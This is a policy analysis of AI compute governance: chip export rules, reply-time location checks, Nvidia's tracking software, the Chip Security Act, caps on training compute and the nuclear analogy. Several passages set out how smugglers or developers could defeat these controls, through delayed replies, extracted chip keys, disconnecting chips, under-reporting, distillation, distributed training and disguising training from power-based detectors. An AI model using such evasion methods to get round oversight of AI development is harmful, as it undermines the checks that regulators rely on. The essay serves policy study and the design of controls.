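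Officials can change export rules quickly, but this is also a weakness because they can remove a rule just as fast. A Chinese buyer may therefore spend less time waiting for a more favourable policy than it would need to defeat a chip's technical limits. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips worldwide and set quantities for different groups of countries. The next administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In December 2025 the government also began approving sales to China of the H200, a chip it had previously blocked. Eastland reports that Nvidia later said it had stopped selling the chip under those licences.

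In March 2026 the government considered a draft rule that, according to press reports at the time, would have allowed small exports on easier terms if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster, much as the fixed set would do in hardware. The Commerce Department reportedly withdrew the draft from review the same month. The published summaries of the November rule mention no such condition. The rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients as long as the parties report each transaction monthly.

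### Locating a chip by its reply time

Because the owner of a smuggled chip can falsify documents about its location, location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs and returns it, as in attestation, and the landmark measures the round-trip time, which limits how far away the chip can be.

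Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. In the reply time t the signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the chip's distance d can't exceed

d = 200,000 × t ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It may be much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment causes delays.

A cautious regulator should use the speed of light in air instead, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Financial traders already send orders by microwave radio because it is faster than fibre, and a smuggler could do the same over part of the route.

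| Reply time | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

Singapore is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hainan or mainland China, even if the signal travelled by radio. Checking location from Hanoi is much harder, because the city is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to show that the chip was in Vietnam, and the chip might take longer than that just to sign the message. Subtracting a normal signing time isn't safe, since a cheat with faster equipment could use the difference to hide extra distance.

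Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. Tim Fist, a former engineer who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would give a country-level location, which was still far more than BIS had. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found the method much less precise than GPS but good enough to help enforce export controls. However, an owner can make a GPS receiver show any location by feeding it false signals.

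### Delay, relays, stolen keys and silence

An owner can easily delay a chip's replies. Delay can't make the chip appear closer than it is, but each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres, assuming fibre, to the radius within which it could be. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore always takes 50 milliseconds to reply, it might be in Shenzhen or might have a poor connection. AI Frontiers treats an unusually large area as a warning sign in itself. Repeated tests help to separate the two cases because congestion varies, so a chip that really is in Singapore should eventually return a fast reply, and one is enough to show that it is nearby. If its replies stay slow for weeks, that is a good reason to inspect the site in person.

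A relay does not help a smuggler much either, because it hides the chip's internet address but not its distance from the landmark. Suppose the chip is in Shenzhen and a computer in Singapore relays its messages. The computer is near the landmark, but it can't sign the random number, so it has to wait for the chip to do so. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the round trip by fibre adds at least 26 milliseconds.

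An extracted key is a much more serious problem. If the computer in Singapore holds a copy of the chip's private key, it can sign the number itself and reply in a millisecond, wherever the chip is. A fast reply therefore proves only that a copy of the key is nearby. TEE.fail showed that attestation keys can be extracted from server processors with cheap equipment. But if each AI chip has its own key and only laboratory work can extract it, a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to do that work 10,000 times. A software flaw that exposed the keys would remove this protection.

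The easiest way to evade a location check is to switch the chip off or run it without a connection to the landmark. The missing reply doesn't reveal where the chip is. It could be in a warehouse, broken, in a data centre that bans outside connections for security reasons, or in China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that reply-time checks give little information during shipping and storage, when much smuggling takes place. A reply also goes out of date quickly, since a chip can be moved from Singapore to Shenzhen in a day.

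Failures to respond to location checks are more informative when many chips are involved. Suppose a data centre has 2,000 chips and normally has 2 per cent of them, or 40, out of service. If 600 fail to respond for a month, no single failure proves anything, but the owner needs to explain why the number is so high. A regulator therefore needs a rule about how long chips may go without responding and what happens after that. Without one, a smuggler faces no penalty for disconnecting chips from the network.

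IAPS suggests using reply times as the first check and following up anomalies by video or in person. It notes that an owner can stage a video inspection or fake it with AI. The two checks are more useful together because a dummy server that might pass an inspection cannot sign a reply, and an inspector can see that a computer replying with a stolen key is not a rack of AI chips.

### What checking costs, and Nvidia's software

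Reply-time checks are cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Infobae, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in September 2026 that they were the least expensive option in the Chip Security Act, whose other options include inspections and company declarations. *MIT Technology Review* judged them the hardest of the three to evade. These cost estimates cover only measuring and recording replies. Investigating suspicious replies would cost more, and how much more would depend on how many honest owners had unreliable connections.

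To use Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, data-centre staff install an open-source program on their servers that sends information such as the chips' temperature, workload and location to Nvidia's cloud service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that operators could decline to use the original version, which made it unlikely to stop smuggling. The tool also cannot switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country.

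Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that South-East Asian cloud companies had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI, outside the United States. It also said that it would continue to visit customers after delivery, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The requirement is a contractual limit with a software check attached, and Nvidia has considerable power to enforce it because it controls the supply of chips.

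The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, fewer than CNAS's central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The owner of a Hopper server controls the machine that produces the data, and could falsify the data without having to forge a signature. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin or how it will verify locations, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing.

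The requirement is most likely to help with established cloud companies that want more chips next year. A shell company that plans to buy once and disappear has no such reason to comply, although it may now find it harder to make that purchase.

### The Chip Security Act

As of early December 2026, American law did not require chips to have any location check, but Congress was close to changing that. The Chip Security Act has become less demanding since its introduction in May 2025. The original text, published by Rep. Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make exporters fit advanced chips with location verification.

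A version that its House sponsor offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026 allows a year. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic inspections, declarations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and reply-time checks through a landmark. The department could require different mechanisms for different countries and buyers. It could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to report failed checks and apparent tampering.

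The choice of mechanism will matter more than the general requirement. If the department mostly accepts inspections and declarations, the law will formalise methods that the Super Micro defendants allegedly defeated with dummy servers and labels. The amendment also applies only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already abroad would not need a mechanism if it stays with its present owner.

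The text states that nothing in it directs the department to require the most controversial controls: a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. This is a little weaker than a ban, because it does not stop the department from using other powers to impose them. The department could waive the text's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, provided that ordinary export powers had failed to deal with foreign competition.

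A less noticed provision would require the department, within two years, to study stronger mechanisms and estimate the cost of defeating them "at-scale". An official estimate of the cost per chip, which the debate currently lacks, would help show whether a control can stop a large buyer, though the department might classify that part of its report.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. This is a small amount for tracking goods worth billions, and it may mean the department would leave most of the work to exporters.

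The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and, according to Infobae, called its requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible. "Untested" is fair, because nobody has yet run location checks on millions of chips whose owners want to fake the results. The claim that the requirements may be unfeasible is harder to accept, since one of the association's largest members now requires location tracking of some customers. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

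The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised another objection, that compulsory location features could introduce security weaknesses into the systems that rely on the chips. Some trade groups compared the bill with the Clipper chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that a location check does not let anyone read a user's data. The comparison is weak on that point, but attackers can try to exploit any additional code that answers messages from outside. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring a separate, very simple program to handle the replies.

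### Other bills

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the three texts had changed little. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, but at that point it had not published the final text or voted on it.

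The AI Overwatch Act limits which chips companies may sell rather than tracking where they go. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes an earlier House version that would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The version cleared for the defence bill would stop sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against using such chips remotely in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added provisions of this kind in November.

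An act of Congress would make these limits harder to reverse. A president can currently relax chip controls by changing a rule or approving a licence, as happened with the H200. Repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers, though a waiver like the one in the Huizenga text would leave the president some discretion.

The November rule on data centres has a similar weakness, because it regulates remote use indirectly, through conditions on the hardware. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly. The House has passed it, but it was not among the three bills that Scott cleared. According to The Standard, Nvidia warned in July that the proposal could have a material effect on its business. The company now says it supports legislation to authorise the new rule.

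Even if all these bills pass, a regulator who finds a chip in the wrong country will be unable to stop it from working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. This would combine the location check with a version of the usage licences described earlier, so a smuggler who kept a chip from responding to checks would eventually lose the use of it. It would also make chips depend on outside permission, which Nvidia and its foreign customers have resisted most strongly.

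## Caps on training compute

Export rules and location checks restrict who can use advanced chips, and where. A government could instead forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set number of operations. No country appears to do this yet. Existing laws use training compute only to decide which developers have extra duties, and a developer that accepts those duties can train as large a model as it can afford.

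### Thresholds and ceilings

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to assess and reduce the models' systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). The revoked Executive Order 14110 also used 10^26, but set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

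These laws rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies could provide a partial check, because they already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. They could warn a regulator when a customer reached some fraction of a threshold, without reading the customer's code. This check would not cover developers that train on their own chips.

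The most detailed proposal for a ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of AI much more capable than people. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

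Developers have already trained models above this ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal under it. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chip itself enforce the ceiling, as part of a "Compute Pause Button". A simple counter on each chip would not be enough, because a chip performing 10^15 operations a second completes about 3 × 10^22 in a year whether it is answering customers' questions or doing a small share of an enormous training run. The paper's preferred version therefore uses the sealed guard processors described earlier, which do not exist yet. Each processor would attach a signed receipt to its intermediate results, stating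 how much computation had gone into them. The next chip would add its own work to the total, and training would stop at the limit.

| Rule | Limit | What happens above it | Who measures | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties | The developer | Legal penalties |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Extra duties | The developer | Penalties of up to $1 million |
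| MIRI draft treaty, new models | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Inspectors, using the developer's code and data | Refusal of approval, then sanctions or stronger action |
| MIRI draft treaty, clusters | 16 H100s or equivalent | The chips must be at a declared, monitored site | National authorities and inspectors | Inspections and chip tracking |
| Pause button | For an international body to set | Training stops | The chip | The chip |

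### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it was trained on can estimate its training compute. Suppose the model has N parameters and trains on D tokens. To process one token, a chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This forward pass produces a prediction. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust each parameter, and takes about twice as many operations. The total is

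C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

For a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens,

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, would reach 63 per cent of the EU threshold, and more than six times MIRI's ceiling, in about 18 days.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10^25 and put the model above the EU threshold.

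An inspector who doubts a developer's figure can check it against the hardware used. For DeepSeek-V3, dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by 2.8 million chip-hours gives 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a plausible third of the H800's full 16-bit speed. This check is rough, because an inspector who knew only the chip-hours and assumed that the chips ran at 20 to 50 per cent of full speed would estimate anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 operations. A developer slightly over a threshold could therefore claim to be under it without obviously contradicting its hardware records.

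The formula covers only one pass through the training data. The next table uses invented examples to show how much compute other work can add for the same 70-billion-parameter model.

| Work outside the formula | Operations | Example | Additional FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 6ND for each run | Twenty trial runs, each 5% of full size | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 2 per parameter of the model that writes each token | A 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens | 4 × 10^24 |
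| Reinforcement learning | 2N for each token the model writes, plus 6N for each token it learns from | The model writes 1 trillion tokens and learns from a quarter of them | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Answering users | 2N per token | 100 billion tokens a day for a year | 5.1 × 10^24 |

Whether this work counts depends on the legal text. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward the total. MIRI's definition of a training run covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, but does not mention generating data. It also stops a developer from reducing the count by using lower-precision numbers.

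Neither text counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. This omission matters more now that "reasoning" models can often give better answers by working for longer, because a model that stayed under a training cap could still become more capable after training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that governments might then also have to monitor how people run models. But if dangerous performance took a lot of computation for each answer, it might be possible only in large clusters that a treaty already covered.

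### Under-reporting and copying

Under-reporting is the simplest way around a rule that relies on developers' own figures. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips running at 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs nearly $140 million, so California's maximum penalty would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of the run. But the duties are fairly light, so a developer would gain little by hiding a run. A ban would create a much stronger motive, because a developer could have the model only by hiding the run.

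Large training runs are hard to hide from outsiders as well as from staff. Even a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and at 700 watts per chip, the chips alone would use nearly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Ansari cautions that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

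Somebody has to combine the records of several cloud companies, link customers that use different names, and know which jobs were training to notice a run split among those companies.

Distillation is harder to address. A developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and so gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount at which monitoring would start under MIRI's treaty.

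Counting the computation that produced the examples would add little in this case. Including all of the stronger model's training would add a lot, but it could give a university's small model the same legal status as the frontier model it learned from. Distillation is limited because the smaller model usually falls short of the stronger one, and somebody has to train the stronger one first. A worldwide ceiling would prevent that for new models, so distillation is a bigger problem for thresholds that only trigger duties and for ceilings that apply in only some countries.

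### Training across distant sites

The INTELLECT-1 project trained a model across continents over ordinary internet connections. In methods of this kind, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. The copies diverge as they train separately, which wastes some of the computation.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which the work runs across several clusters, such as those of one company, from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own hardware. Policy discussions often confuse the two. A regulator can hold a company responsible for all its sites, but may find nobody it can order to stop a community project.

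According to Rahman, the largest published run with these low-communication methods produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, so communication caused little delay. The model matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was nearly three years old by then. The run's compute was about half of MIRI's ceiling and a twentieth of the EU threshold.

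*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, tests a version that tolerates hardware failures. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way matched the quality of models trained in the ordinary way. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the method spent 88 per cent of its running time on useful training, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional method adapted to cope with failures.

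Larger runs have only been modeled. Rahman calculates that training to 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as training at one site, and concludes that a determined developer could exceed every current threshold without using a large cluster. This conclusion requires a long extrapolation, because the efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Rahman could also be underestimating how easy evasion will be, because the methods are still improving.

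A single site may not have enough electricity for the largest training runs, so companies have a legitimate reason to improve distributed training methods and will continue the research whether or not anybody wants to evade a cap. But an evader who spreads chips across several sites still needs the chips, and needs more of them because distributed training is less efficient. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain relevant. Rahman favours tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers over trying to identify training in internet traffic, most of which is encrypted.

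### Recognising training from outside

A cloud company or inspector can look for signs of training in a chip's physical behaviour without reading the model or its data. Because of the backward pass, training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a finished model. It also updates the model's parameters at regular intervals, which leaves a pattern in the chip's electricity use.

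Three studies tested this against operators who try to disguise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected about 117 chip-hours of data from nine types of chip, using nine readings that Nvidia's software already provides, including power draw, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a probe on the chip's power supply to record 930 five-second samples of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to make longer recordings, totalling 23.4 hours.

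| Study | Accuracy on undisguised work | Detection of disguised training of a kind not used to build the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% | 95.2% on average, but 43–87% when the evader had studied the detector |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% | At least 99% for three of four disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an additional test |
| Kimpson | Up to 0.6% of permitted work wrongly flagged | At least 99.9% |

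Unlike the others, Kimpson's detector learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so the inspector does not have to anticipate every way of disguising training. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors looking for large training runs could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips raised them together. But Kimpson tested only one chip, running a model of 168 million parameters. The monitor can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the permitted work. Inspectors could test the monitor with a known training job, but that does not reveal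 every such fault.

The choice of signal also determines whom the detector can be used against. A cloud company monitoring a customer can trust its own software readings, but a regulator monitoring the owner of the chips can't, because the owner could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on hardware that prevents such forgery. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but the host has to let the inspector in to attach it.

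All three detectors show whether a chip is training, which is enough to enforce a ban on training at a particular site. They do not measure how many operations a run has used, so to enforce a ceiling of 10^24 operations, an inspector would also have to work out which chips were training the same model and add up their operations.

### How fast a cap erodes

Evasion may matter less in the long run than better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a result that takes C₀ today will take

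C(t) = C₀ ÷ r^t

after t years. Barnett reports estimates of r from 3 to 60. The table applies them to a result that needs 10^25 FLOP today, along with a middle value of 6.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it falls below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
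| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

After three years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 8,000. A cap could be useful for years at the lowest rate, but at the highest it would be out of date before most treaties could take effect. The highest rate may not last for three years, so its later entries are the least reliable.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same result, because a change that helps a model with mathematics may do little for its other abilities. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues use a rate of a factor of 3 per year, but they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of progress at their usual rate.

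Thresholds that only trigger duties have a further problem, because developers are also using more compute. Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while efficient models with the abilities that once justified the threshold fall below it. Some researchers have recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because it covers a growing number of ordinary models, but the efficient models that fall below it are a reason to lower it.

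### Lowering the cap

The obvious way to offset erosion is to lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a ceiling of 10^24 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. This schedule would depend on the rate of improvement, which nobody knows well. If the true rate were six times a year, the ceiling after three years would be eight times too high. If it were two, the ceiling would be more than three times stricter than necessary and would block harmless projects.

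Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the limit using tests of what models can do. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier ones, the panel would lower the limit. This method responds to real progress, but only after somebody has trained the more efficient model. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities that nobody thought to look for, so the group recommends a large safety margin.

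The rules for changing a threshold matter as much as the technical evidence. The European Commission can revise the EU threshold without a new law, but the AI Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. A government whose companies were close to the limit would have good reason to refuse.

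As the cap on training compute falls, it also affects owners of fewer and fewer chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their treaty would leave unmonitored, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the same result took only 3.7 × 10^22 operations three years later, those chips could produce it in 27 days. To keep the two-year delay, the treaty would have to require monitoring of anyone with more than the computing power of 0.6 of an H100. Scher and colleagues accept that governments might be unable to monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

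### Capping clusters instead of runs

A cluster is easier to verify than a training run because inspectors can count chips but have to reconstruct a run from records. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, is well below the size they are confident agencies could find.

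A cluster cap must also cover training spread across distant sites. MIRI's draft treats chips in different places as one cluster if they have fast connections or work together on a job, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection. The draft also limits the total memory on an unmonitored cluster's AI chips to 1,280 gigabytes, because that memory has to hold the model's parameters and the intermediate results used to adjust them during training. This limit makes it harder to assemble a large run from small sites, though training methods that use less memory would weaken its effect.

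A cluster cap limits speed, so a patient developer could make up for it with time. Developers rarely do this today, because a run that lasts too long loses to one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Rahman uses a formula for the longest worthwhile run:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending, expressed as continuous rates. At recent rates, T is about 4.5 months. If a treaty slowed growth to 50 per cent a year for algorithmic efficiency, 6 per cent for hardware efficiency and 3 per cent for spending, T would rise to about two years. A successful treaty would therefore make slow, hidden training more worthwhile, although a two-year project would also give inspectors and whistleblowers more time to expose it.

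The treaty would mainly burden people with no interest in evading it. Data centres could go on running existing models, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to approved sites and use them remotely. Foreign inspectors would work in buildings that hold trade secrets and, in some cases, military systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They consider this acceptable because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller would have little reason to accept the same terms.

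### Restricting algorithm research

The remaining option is to slow the erosion. MIRI's treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines inspections, and would restrict larger training runs to approved methods. Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, argues that governments would probably need some restriction of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months.

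Even a partly effective restriction could greatly slow the fall in the compute needed for a given result. If that compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, it drops a thousandfold in 6.3 years. At a factor of 1.5, the rate Rahman assumes under the treaty, this takes 17 years. But Rahman's rate is a guess about how well the restriction would work, since no government has tried one.

Authorities would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and checking the methods used in monitored training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Monitoring so few people is conceivable, but it would mean tracking people who had done nothing wrong. Some could move to a country outside the treaty, and states that refused to open their military laboratories could not easily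 prove that they had no secret programme. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

The forbidden work would also be hard to define. A method that halves the cost of training a frontier model may also save electricity or help a university train a small medical model. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but many efficiency improvements apply to both narrow and general models. Companies would also have to stop publishing, and perhaps stop making, improvements that lower their own costs.

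A research restriction could not undo earlier algorithmic progress, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Governments can dismantle a cluster or stop supplying it with chips, but they cannot make researchers forget a published method. If algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year and the restriction came three years late, the compute cap would have to start 27 times lower to have the same effect.

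## Where the reactor comparison holds for chips and where it fails

MIRI's proposed treaty would send inspectors into data centres to count chips, and Ansari wants chips to show tampering much as nuclear inspectors' seals do. Both ideas come from nuclear inspection, which deals mostly with large machines and scarce materials. How well they transfer depends on how closely a restricted chip resembles a machine like the redesigned reactor at Arak.

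### A reactor and a chip on six points

| Point | Redesigned reactor | Restricted AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | One at Arak, about 220 research reactors worldwide | Thousands in a large cluster, millions worldwide |
| Ease of finding them | A large fixed building, visible to satellites | A single chip is easy to hide, but a large cluster draws a lot of power and gives off heat |
| Time to build a substitute | Years | Weeks or months to buy or smuggle another chip, years to build an advanced chip factory |
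| Does one successful attack unlock the rest? | No | Yes with a firmware flaw or a stolen signing key, no with laboratory work on each chip |
| Ageing | Useful for decades, and a first bomb still takes about 8 kg of plutonium | Loses much of its value within several years, while better algorithms need less computation |
| Outside inspection | Inspectors can check the design, and satellites can watch the site if inspectors leave | Inspectors can count chips but can't see what the chips are calculating |

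The difference in numbers matters most. IAEA staff could look at Arak's one reactor vessel and confirm that it was unusable. Nobody can do that for a million chips, so inspectors have to examine a sample and accept some risk of missing a violation. In this respect chips resemble Iran's cylinders of enriched uranium more than its reactor.

Factories are the part of the chip industry most like a reactor. Advanced ones are few, enormous and slow to build, and they depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. But an owner who wants an unrestricted chip doesn't need a factory if somebody will sell, rent or smuggle them the chip, whereas Iran had no such market for reactors.

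Attacks also spread differently. If Iran had rebuilt the old Arak core, no other converted reactor would have changed, but a flaw in a chip's firmware can unlock every chip of the same model.

Time both weakens and strengthens a limit on chips. The computation needed for a given AI result falls every year, so a fixed limit restricts less, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes. But a country that loses access to new chips soon falls behind, while India's CIRUS reactor went on making plutonium for decades after Canada stopped helping.

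An inspector who knows a reactor's fuel and power can calculate the most plutonium it could make in a year. An inspector can similarly use a chip's design to calculate the most operations it could perform in a year, but can't tell from this whether the chip was used by a hospital or a missile programme.

### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address.

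| Problem | Nuclear history the authors use | One lesson they draw |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | From the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control | Secrecy is unreliable, since Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
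| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms-control treaties | Governments may find chips easier to control than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Rules and liability law for nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set level |

None of these categories covers how long an altered machine stays altered, though the third comes closest. The works also agree that the comparison is limited because software is intangible, AI advances very fast, private companies lead its development, and governments do not share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Citing Sastry and colleagues, Hatz adds that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the nuclear field has no equivalent of a trained model that its developer releases for anyone to copy.

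Hatz nevertheless finds the comparison useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify failed approaches to avoid, and gets people to consider radical proposals. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar. Her conclusion is reasonable, but the way she selected works favours it. Of those that discussed the comparison, she included only those that examined a nuclear case in enough depth and made recommendations for AI, and an author who thought the comparison worthless would rarely have done both.

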